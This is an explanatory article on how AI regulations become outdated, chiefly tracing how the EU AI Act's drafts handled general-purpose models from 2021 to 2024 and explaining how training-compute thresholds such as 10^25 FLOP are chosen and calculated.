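# AI rules overtaken by developments their drafters did not anticipate

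## What it means for an AI rule to be overtaken

An AI rule is overtaken when it no longer does what its drafters wanted because the technology or its use changed in a way the text did not allow for. Two cases come up most often. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by their intended use. The draft did not provide for general-purpose models, which can write letters, produce software and screen job applicants, and which other companies can build into their own products. The other case concerns rules that identify the most powerful models by how much computation was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to reach the same ability with less training, and to get better answers by using more computation when the model is running. In both cases, ordinary technical and commercial progress was enough to undermine the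 rule, even if nobody tried to evade it.

### Training, use and general-purpose models

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an output. Training means finding good values for those numbers. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months, on thousands of chips for the largest models. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. A developer pays for a training run once, while inference costs something every time anyone uses the model. A single answer costs far less than the training run, but a developer can spend more on a hard question by letting the model work longer, which often produces a better result.

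Engineers measure both kinds of work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic additions and multiplications that chips carry out. In AI rules, a FLOP figure is a total number of operations, not a chip's speed. Training compute is the total for training one model. Under the AI Act as adopted, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. A chip doing a million billion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about twelve days. Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation, so a threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

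Legislators care about what a model can do, but that is hard to measure, especially before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance and count it afterwards, so it serves as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that a rule uses in place of what its drafters care about.

General-purpose models are fairly recent. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how developers used to collect a new labelled dataset and build a new model for every task. These models could be very narrow. One that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did significantly worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s developers began adapting large existing models to new tasks. From about 2020 they trained "foundation models" on so much varied data that one model could serve a wide range of applications.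 The final AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that others can integrate into their own systems.

The builder of a tumour detector knows what it is for, so a regulator can judge the risk from that purpose. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of its eventual uses. A company that turns the model into a hiring tool knows that use, but usually had no part in training the model and may be unable to examine it.

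### How a proposal becomes EU law

Whether drafters could have known about a development depends on when they fixed the text, and an EU law takes shape over several years. The Commission writes the proposal, and then the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the European Parliament must agree on the same wording. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and ambassadors handle the political ones. The governments often settle a common position, called a general approach, before Parliament votes on its own. In Parliament, a committee member called the rapporteur drafts the report and later leads the negotiations. The two institutions then look for a compromise in informal three-way meetings with the Commission, called trilogues, and each must formally approve the result.

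Neither institution faces a deadline at the first reading. From the second reading, each has three months, which can be extended by one. Few laws get far enough for those limits to matter. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the institutions adopt more than 85% of laws under this procedure at the end of the first reading or the beginning of the second. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* gives the figure as 100% for the parliamentary term that ended in 2024. So negotiators can usually keep amending a draft for as long as they need, which gives them time to address a new development if they want to.

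People may not have to comply with an EU law until long after it is adopted. A law enters into force on a date set in its text or on the twentieth day after publication, but, as the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) explains, it has legal effect from its date of application, which can be much later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year after that. Changing an adopted law normally means starting again with a new proposal, though the Commission can alter limited parts of a law through a delegated act where the text allows it.

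### Four ways it happens

The simplest way for a rule to be overtaken is for a new development to fit none of its categories. The 2021 draft of the AI Act is the main example here, and there are many outside AI. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), a study of how technological change causes legal problems, discusses the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted copyright owners to receive compensation for digital copying, and it wrote the Act for the digital tapes used at the time. Most copying then moved to the internet, so the Act stayed in force but applied to little.

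A rule can also fail because its proxy stops tracking what it stands for, as when a model trained with little computation matches one trained with a great deal. Bennett Moses describes a nineteenth-century parallel. Some American states wanted to keep the open range available to cattle drovers, so their legislatures let farmers recover damages from a cattle owner only if the farmers had put up a proper fence. Then barbed wire made it cheap to fence large areas. Farmers did so, and the statutes no longer kept the range open. The policy had depended on fences being expensive, though the statutes didn't mention their price. A compute threshold depends in much the same way on how much ability a given amount of computation produces.

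Third, a rule may cover far more or far fewer cases than its drafters planned. A threshold meant for a handful of leading developers could cover dozens of companies once more of them can afford the computation. This can happen even if the proxy still works. Every model above the threshold may be as capable as the drafters expected, but the regulator may have too few staff to supervise them all. In an older example from food law, the US Congress in 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when people thought such substances were rare. Later testing found a great many. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts would not let them, and Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the ban until 1996.

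Finally, a rule may apply too late. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before that deadline. The new date is 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began. Such a delay leaves high-risk systems without those duties for longer and gives the technology more time to move away from what the drafters had in mind, though it does not in itself make the text wrong.

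One article of a law can be out of date while the next works as intended, so it helps to specify which provision has failed and what caused it to fail. The arrival of ChatGPT caused problems for the AI Act's risk categories, but it does not seem to have caused any for the ban on social scoring in the same law. The familiar picture of law losing a race against technology leaves out such differences because, as Bennett Moses points out, it treats each as a single thing at some measurable stage of progress.

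### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Most discussions of law and new technology go back to one of two ideas. The older is the dilemma of control, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, it is easy to change course because few people depend on it, but many of its social effects are still unknown because they appear only once it is widely used. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

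Some technologies have been brought under control in time over the past half-century, so the dilemma can't be taken literally. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* looks at where control has worked. Much of the success came where a new technology did harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and regulators already understood exhaust. Control has proved harder in other areas, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities." Parson writes mainly about environmental, health and safety risks, so applying this to AI is an inference, but the phrase describes a general-purpose model very well. Anyone drafting an AI rule should probably expect the dilemma to be more severe than it was for car exhaust.

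In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument, including his remedy. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can correct later, and making systems less sensitive to mistakes, rather than relying on better prediction. For a legislator, the equivalent would be choosing a clause that is easy to amend over one that works only if a forecast comes true.

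The second idea, the pacing problem, is usually stated as the claim that technology changes faster than legal institutions can respond. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the main arguments. In his contribution, Marchant divides the problem into two parts: legislators write laws as if the world will stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react.

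Marchant's example of a law written for a static world is the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress imposed graduated requirements on areas with too much ozone and tied them to the ozone standard then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard periodically. When the agency tightened it in 1997, the graduated requirements no longer made sense. According to the volume's introduction, anyone who seriously considered the prospect of scientific advances would have anticipated the mismatch.

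The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap but call for different remedies. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but do little about the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still not know what to put in the law. The ozone case fits neither idea very well, since Congress had the relevant information in its own statute and speed was not the obstacle to using it.

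The EU procedure shows the dilemma on a small scale. A few officials can rewrite any article while the Commission is still drafting, but that is when they know least about the technology the law will apply to. Everyone knows more after adoption, when even a modest change can require two institutions to agree again.

### Judging a particular case

People can too easily conclude that an outdated rule's drafters were careless, or that nobody could have known. Bennett Moses notes that people tend to excuse lawmakers when technology has changed. Critics may accuse them of responding too slowly, but not necessarily of having made a mistake at the start. Whether lawmakers deserve this excuse depends on three questions.

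1. Was the development known when the drafters wrote the text?
2. Did the drafters hear of it?
3. Would knowing have changed the text?

The first question separates two kinds of gap that Bennett Moses traces to the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Friedrich Waismann. Hart's standard example is a rule about vehicles in a park, which leaves bicycles and roller skates in doubt. A thoughtful drafter can remove that doubt by listing them. Waismann argued that something can always arise that no drafter could have listed. The American rules on exchanging evidence before trial, written in the 1930s, covered "documents, papers, books, accounts, letters, photographs, objects, or tangible things". The drafters almost certainly did not foresee computers, and nobody would blame them for that. An amendment in 1970 added computer data. For an AI rule, the relevant evidence is what researchers had published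 and what companies were selling when the drafters settled the wording, though a development can be well known to specialists and still obscure to everyone else.

To answer the second question, one can look at consultation responses, records of expert meetings and the drafters' own impact assessment. But a large consultation attracts so many predictions that one is likely to look right in hindsight. A warning counts for more if it named the development, identified the part of the draft that would fail, and came while someone could still act on it.

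The third question is the hardest because it asks about something that did not happen. Drafters sometimes accept a poor fit on purpose, for reasons that Bennett Moses says include clarity, ease of application, haste and political compromise. A drafter may choose a compute threshold knowing that it will fit less well over time, because the alternatives are vaguer. More foresight would not have changed that threshold, though it might have led the drafter to add a way of updating it. The best available evidence of what drafters would have done is usually what legislators did once they had the information.

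If nobody knew of the development, or specialists knew but the drafters did not, the failure was one of foresight. Where specialists knew, wider consultation might have helped, as might a scenario test, which checks before adoption how a text would work in several plausible futures. If the drafters had a clear warning and left the text alone, they lacked time, agreement or political will, and better forecasting would not have helped. Parson draws a similar line between knowing enough about a risk to choose a response and having the legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out.

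People who followed the AI Act disagree about whether its drafters had warning of systems like ChatGPT. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) replies that the non-profit Future of Life Institute and others had pointed out the gap in the public consultation of August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and so has an interest in showing that it was right. The two accounts are compatible, because legislators can know that a kind of model exists and still be surprised when an estimated 100 million people are using one within about two months.

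A warning in August 2021 came four months after the Commission had published its proposal, too late to improve that text, but more than two years before the Council and Parliament agreed on the final one. The open questions are what the Commission could have learned by April from published research and products already on sale, and what the Council and Parliament did with the warning from that autumn on.

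## How the EU AI Act's first draft missed general-purpose models

The proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had strict duties and one selling a spam filter none, even if both products used the same technique. The Commission had good reason to focus on uses, because techniques change quickly while employers will go on hiring and banks will go on lending, so a law about uses ought to last longer. But the approach depended on every system having a definite use.

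### How the proposal sorted systems

The proposal had four levels of risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Most of its duties fell on "high-risk" systems. It required only that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake, and it set no specific duties for everything else.

A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by EU safety laws for goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Or it could have a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight sensitive areas, including employment and law enforcement.

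Annex III classified systems by their intended use. The employment entry, for example, covered systems "intended to be used" for recruitment. The provider specified the intended use in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider was the company that developed a system, or had someone develop it, and put it on the market under its own name. A company's own description of its product therefore largely determined which duties it had.

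### A language model that screens job applicants

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it online. The developer's website describes the model as a tool for working with text and mentions no particular industry. A software company builds a program around the model that reads job applications, scores them and produces a shortlist. The company sells the program under its own name to an employer.

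Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the software company is the provider of a high-risk system. Before selling the program, it must manage the risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the program meets the law's requirements. Then it must register the program in an EU database, monitor how it performs after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days. The employer's duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions and watch for problems.

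The developer has none of these duties, because it did not intend its model for recruitment or for any other listed use. If it also offered the model as a chatbot, it would have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. The duty to disclose deepfakes covered images, audio and video, but not text.

This leaves the software company responsible for things it can't control. It did not choose the text the developer trained the model on and may not know what was in it, yet the proposal gave authorities a right to full access to the provider's training data. The company can run its own tests, for instance by submitting the same application under different names. If the scores differ, it can change its instructions to the model or withdraw the program. But only the developer can look for the cause in the training and fix it for everyone. Other companies using the same model would have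 to discover the fault themselves.

An employer might paste job applications into a developer's own general-purpose chatbot instead of using a hiring program. Under the proposal, a company became a provider if it changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, but the chatbot was not high-risk to begin with. On a plain reading, nobody would have had the high-risk duties, though the applicants would have faced much the same danger as with a hiring program. The subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares fitting such systems into the law to putting a square peg into a round hole.

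### What the Commission checked before publishing

The European Commission expected the law to last. The memorandum that opens its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) describes the framework as "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". It also proposes a "single future-proof definition of AI" and ways to adapt the law as technology changes.

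The draft defined AI systems using a list of techniques in an annex. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) objected that the list covered only existing methods, though the Commission could amend it. The definition did cover language models, because they are a form of machine learning, which was on the list. The problem was the classification of high-risk uses, which the Commission had much less power to update. It could add a use to Annex III only if the use fell within one of the eight areas already listed and posed at least as much risk as the uses already there. A general-purpose model belongs to no particular area, so the Commission could not have used this power to add one.

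The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study of problems and options that accompanied the proposal, uses the term "general-purpose" to describe AI as a whole, much as economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Its section on technology contrasts programs that follow hand-written rules with programs that learn from data, and a footnote adds that most AI systems were still rule-based. The section doesn't discuss a single trained model that many unrelated products could share. According to its table of contents, the assessment spends less than one of its roughly ninety pages on the section about how the problem would evolve.

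The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the European Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version of the Act's assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised one early in 2021. Neither opinion in its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) mentions general-purpose models or addresses whether the rules would last. The Board came close to raising these issues when it asked how officials could reliably identify high risks, given that AI systems were complex, unpredictable and continually adapting, and how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty. But in asking about the list, the Board treated changes to it as a burden on business and did not consider that it might change too slowly.

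The Board's opinion also reproduces the Commission's cost estimates, most of which are per application. Meeting the requirements, for example, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying that a system met them would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Estimating costs per application makes sense for a hiring program, but an official reading the table would have had no reason to ask what it would cost to check one model that supported hundreds of applications, or who should pay.

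Public consultation had not filled the gap either. The main consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions. OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that soon became the standard example of a general-purpose system, only in its last weeks. A later consultation, on an outline of the impact assessment, drew just over 130 comments.

### The warnings of August 2021

Outsiders found the problem soon after the proposal was published. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, Brakel predicted that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3. Brakel therefore argued that the law should require an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of sorting systems by a limited set of stated purposes.

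Six days later, researchers in Cambridge and Valencia gave a more detailed warning. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) described a company that adapts a general language model to make decisions in law or healthcare. They found it unclear whether that company or the model's developer would have to meet the requirements, and thought the uncertainty could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to deal with the matter "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also pointed out that people might get important financial, legal or medical advice from digital assistants, which the high-risk categories did not seem to cover. Many people began using ChatGPT for such advice less than a year and a half later.

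This warning was specific and came early enough to act on, but it was easy to overlook. Only one of the nine main recommendations concerned general-purpose systems, in a submission that was "generally very supportive" of the proposal.

The warnings were also more developed than the proposed solutions, so an official who accepted both would still have had to work out what the clause should say. Clarke and colleagues asked the Commission to consider how to regulate high-risk uses of general systems, but did not say how to divide the duties. The complete risk assessment Brakel proposed would have been hard to finish for a model with thousands of possible uses.

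### Article 52a

The Council first responded by proposing to make the gap explicit in the law. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, circulated a partial redraft on 29 November based on written comments from 18 governments. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added Article 52a. Under its first paragraph, selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not in itself make that system subject to the Act. Anyone who used such a system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would count as the provider.

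An accompanying recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, gave the reasoning. It described general-purpose systems as ones that perform widely applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering and translation, and stated that they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The proposal's high-risk duties depended on a system's intended purpose, so they could not apply to a system without one.

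In the hiring example, Article 52a would have settled Clarke and colleagues' question in the developer's favour. The software company would have had all the high-risk duties. So would the employer who pasted applications into a chatbot, because the article covered anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose. An ordinary business would have had to carry out a conformity assessment of a model it neither built nor owned. The article closed the gap in the employer's case, but it gave the duties to the party least able to fulfil them. The recital encouraged developers to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that depended on them, but recitals do not create duties and the article itself did not mention cooperation.

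There was a case for the exemption, since a developer can't sensibly document uses it has never heard of, and rules written for narrow products might have fit a general model so badly that having no rules was better. Some participants in an online discussion of Article 52a defended it along similar lines and welcomed the end of the ambiguity. Another pointed out that it didn't cover a case where people might start using language models as personal chatbots, or even for therapy or medical advice, without any company having put a product on the market for that purpose.

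The Slovenian text's revised definition of AI mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images, a year before ChatGPT appeared. So by November 2021 the Council's drafters knew about the technology and the difficulty of classifying it, and they proposed to leave its developers out.

### The Council changes course

Most of the debate over the following year was about who should have duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) kept most of the Slovenian definition of general-purpose systems but used it to place duties on their developers instead of exempting them. Developers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to the companies that used their systems, keep looking for new risks and undergo an outside conformity assessment.

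The institute's main argument was that European companies were building on mainly American systems they could not fully examine, and that a small firm might find it technically impossible to make such a system comply with the Act. It also argued that assessing the original system once would cost less than hundreds of separate assessments. To show how a flaw could spread, the institute cited research that had found an anti-Muslim bias in one general-purpose system. The same bias could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots.

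A developer can't predict everything its customers will do. The institute conceded this, and asked developers to comply with most of the high-risk requirements only "to the fullest extent possible", a vague standard that a regulator might have struggled to enforce. The idea still had support in Parliament, where Axel Voss, a German member, had already put a version of it into a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee.

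France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and moved towards separate rules for general-purpose systems. Agence Europe reported that national experts discussed a French text on 17 May, with a new definition that included open-source systems. By the autumn, a wider group of campaigners was involved. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes a letter of 25 October in which ten civil society organisations asked that developers have to meet obligations before their systems went on sale. They wanted responsibility to fall on those with control and resources, and noted that only a handful of companies, all rich, made these systems. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, which seems to date from around the same time, opens by naming GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion but not ChatGPT, and calls the question "hotly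 debated".

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council adopted its general approach, which included an Article 4b on general-purpose systems. According to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note to the governments' ambassadors, the article set requirements for general-purpose systems that companies might use in high-risk systems. It also let the Commission adjust those requirements through implementing acts, which are detailed measures the Commission adopts, supervised by national experts. Within about a year, the Council had gone from exempting these developers to regulating them, though it left much of the content for later.

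### Parliament's eleven days

Parliament was much further behind. For the Reuters article *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. They noted that the word "chatbot" appeared only once in the Commission's 108-page proposal. In February 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, they asked Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work, about generative AI. He said the Act would not cover it in depth and called it "another discussion".

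By mid-April his view had changed. On 17 April the dozen members working on the text signed an open letter calling for a world summit on controlling advanced AI. The same day, Tudorache and his co-leader, Brando Benifei, proposed that companies with generative AI systems disclose any copyrighted material they had used in training. Voss wanted companies to ask the owners for permission first, but the others rejected this as too restrictive. The group reached a deal within 11 days, and Tudorache said he was surprised how easily they had agreed.

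Some people inside and outside Parliament wanted to classify ChatGPT itself as high-risk. That would have forced it into the existing categories and treated it as equally risky whether someone used it to write a poem or to reject a job applicant. Parliament instead created a category for foundation models in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, with requirements that applied to a model before anyone built it into a product. Gstrein and colleagues summarise an account by Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, in which the aim was for developers to deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever the final application. The developer of a model used in hiring software would have had to look for bias before the software company received the model.

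The new categories could also become outdated. Parliament's text defined both foundation models and general-purpose systems, and generative AI was debated separately. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) recommended classifying foundation models and generative systems as kinds of general-purpose AI, so that developers of all three would be treated alike. The final Act took a similar approach.

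### The autumn dispute and the final deal

The Council and Parliament now agreed that developers should have duties, but several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, thought Parliament had gone too far and challenged its approach during the negotiations in autumn 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow mandatory codes of conduct instead of detailed rules in the Act. General-purpose AI became one of the most contested parts of the law when the negotiators had already settled much of the rest.

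The matter was still unsettled on 28 November, when the Spanish presidency put a compromise to the ambassadors. Under it, every developer of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document the model, inform the companies building on it and respect copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The compromise presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that it had a significant impact on the EU market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users there.

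Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The deal kept the two tiers, but the duty to evaluate models now applied only to those with systemic risk, and the computing threshold fell to 10^25. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk needed only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May.

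The company selling the hiring program had the high-risk duties throughout. The developer's share changed with almost every text:

| Text | What the developer of the underlying model had to do |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nothing on account of the hiring program |
| Slovenian text, November 2021 | Nothing, under an explicit exemption |
| Council position, December 2022 | Meet requirements for general-purpose systems that companies might use in high-risk ones |
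| Parliament position, June 2023 | Meet requirements for the model before anyone built it into a product |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Document the model, inform companies building on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data; with systemic risk, also evaluate the model, report incidents and secure it |

The final Act therefore kept the Commission's system of classifying AI by its use and added a second set of rules for general-purpose models. The added rules took effect first, and the high-risk duties that the 2021 proposal was designed around still do not apply to hiring programs.

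### Did ChatGPT break the draft?

Gstrein and colleagues' account of surprised legislators and Uuk's account of a known gap are both partly right, but about different institutions.

In the Council's case, Uuk's argument is the stronger one. Twenty-seven governments do not negotiate a new set of duties in six days, and the French text predates ChatGPT by more than six months. The Council's position would probably have been much the same if OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later.

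Uuk's 2026 article makes the process sound smoother than it was. It presents the Slovenian text as the earliest hint of a gap in the Act's structure and the first step in adapting it. Article 52a did acknowledge the gap, but in effect it confirmed that developers were exempt. Uuk was more critical at the time. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) argued that leaving out general-purpose systems had put safety and fundamental rights at risk, and that Article 52a still failed to address the harms. That judgement fits the wording of Article 52a better than the 2026 account does.

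The idea that general-purpose AI surprised the Act's drafters fits Parliament best. Its lead negotiator, Tudorache, expected in February 2023 to leave generative AI largely out of the Act, but two months later he was writing rules for it. Gstrein and colleagues also regard the June 2023 text as the first version to take full account of general-purpose AI. Still, Tudorache's February remark suggests that he already knew about the technology and thought it belonged in another law. Voss had raised the issue in Parliament a year earlier. The change by April was that more people wanted Parliament to act.

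It is harder to say what the law would have looked like without ChatGPT. It would probably have included some duties for developers whose systems might end up in high-risk products, since the Council had already agreed to that by the start of 2023. The copyright rules and the separate tier for the most capable models are less certain. Parliament added the copyright rules after the launch of ChatGPT, while Getty Images was suing over the use of its photographs to train an image generator. Clarke and colleagues had not raised copyright as a concern in 2021. The separate tier also took shape only in 2023. Uuk accepts that the urgency ChatGPT created influenced Parliament's position, so the two sides are closer on this point than the title of Uuk's article, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, suggests.

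They agree even more closely on the Commission's original text. Uuk concedes that the Commission "did not fully anticipate" models that could support thousands of applications, and nothing in the Board's opinions would have prompted it to try. If there was a failure of foresight, it came before April 2021, and whether testing the draft against scenarios would have prevented it depends on what was known by then. By August 2021 the Council had a description of the problem, but it first chose to exempt developers, then spent a year deciding to regulate them. Parliament took until April 2023. A better forecast would have done little to shorten this delay, because the disagreement was over who should carry the duties and whether they belonged in this law at all.

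## How a training-compute threshold is set and measured

The upper tier of the final AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. The negotiators wanted to identify these models before they were finished, so they settled on training compute as the measure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the December 2023 deal, notes that the idea entered the negotiations late. The US government had already used it in October 2023, and California and New York have since written laws that also use it.

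### Why regulators chose training compute

The case for training compute starts from scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many training runs. A language model learns by predicting text, and its average error, known as loss, falls smoothly as developers use more data and parameters, and therefore more computation. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but this relationship is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic. The ability seemed to appear suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for a near miss. Either way, a regulator can roughly judge a model's general capability from its training compute, but cannot reliably tell whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing.

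*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the fullest defence of thresholds at the time. Developers can estimate a model's training compute early because they have to plan a large run and reserve the chips in advance. Measuring it costs little. A cloud company that rents out the chips could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold automatically spares universities and small firms.

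Capability tests and user numbers would track risk better than training compute, but they are available too late to serve as a first check. The law firm Cravath (2026) also favors a clear number on legal grounds, arguing that a qualitative test with several parts would leave companies too unsure whether the rules applied to them.

Heim and Koessler proposed using a training-compute threshold only as a first filter, because some models trained with a lot of computation are harmless and some trained with little are dangerous. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine what precautions it needed. The European and American rules of the time mostly worked this way. Under this approach, catching a harmless model is a much less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one, because the harmless model's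 developer only has to do some testing and paperwork, while the dangerous model may get no official scrutiny.

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in the same year that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agreed that better training methods would weaken the link between computation and risk, but expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the regimes it examined has an independent technical means of confirming a reported compute figure or finding an unreported training run.

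### Two ways of counting

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use any sound method and describe two. One works from the design of the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple approximation:

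training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

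6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, and DeepSeek-V3's is about a third of the threshold. The two companies used similar amounts of data, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters. The guidelines' version of the formula uses total parameters because it is meant for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. Applying it to all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

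The other method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. One of the guidelines' examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the training took about 10^23 FLOP, which is the figure the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. At 40%, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model would fall just short. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider usually has to guess.

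The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, which is too small to move either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 across the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the method of counting mattered little, because the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. The method matters more to a company planning a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which may or may not have to notify the Commission depending on how it counts.

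### Why the EU chose 10^25

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. A prominent research paper of July 2023 had given 10^26 as an example of a suitable threshold, and the Spanish presidency's compromise had used the same number.

The Commission gave only a brief explanation for the lower final figure. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, the Commission indicated at a press conference after the deal that the criterion was meant to include important generative models, but left companies to work out whether their own models met it. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023. If that is right, a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered GPT-4.

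The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a later set of questions and answers, described the aim as singling out the most advanced models at any given time. It put the cost of reaching 10^25 at tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies were developing such models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had planned for. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) wrote that few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. Clark was not a neutral observer, because Anthropic trains models of this size, but his prediction was specific and he made it before the Act became law.

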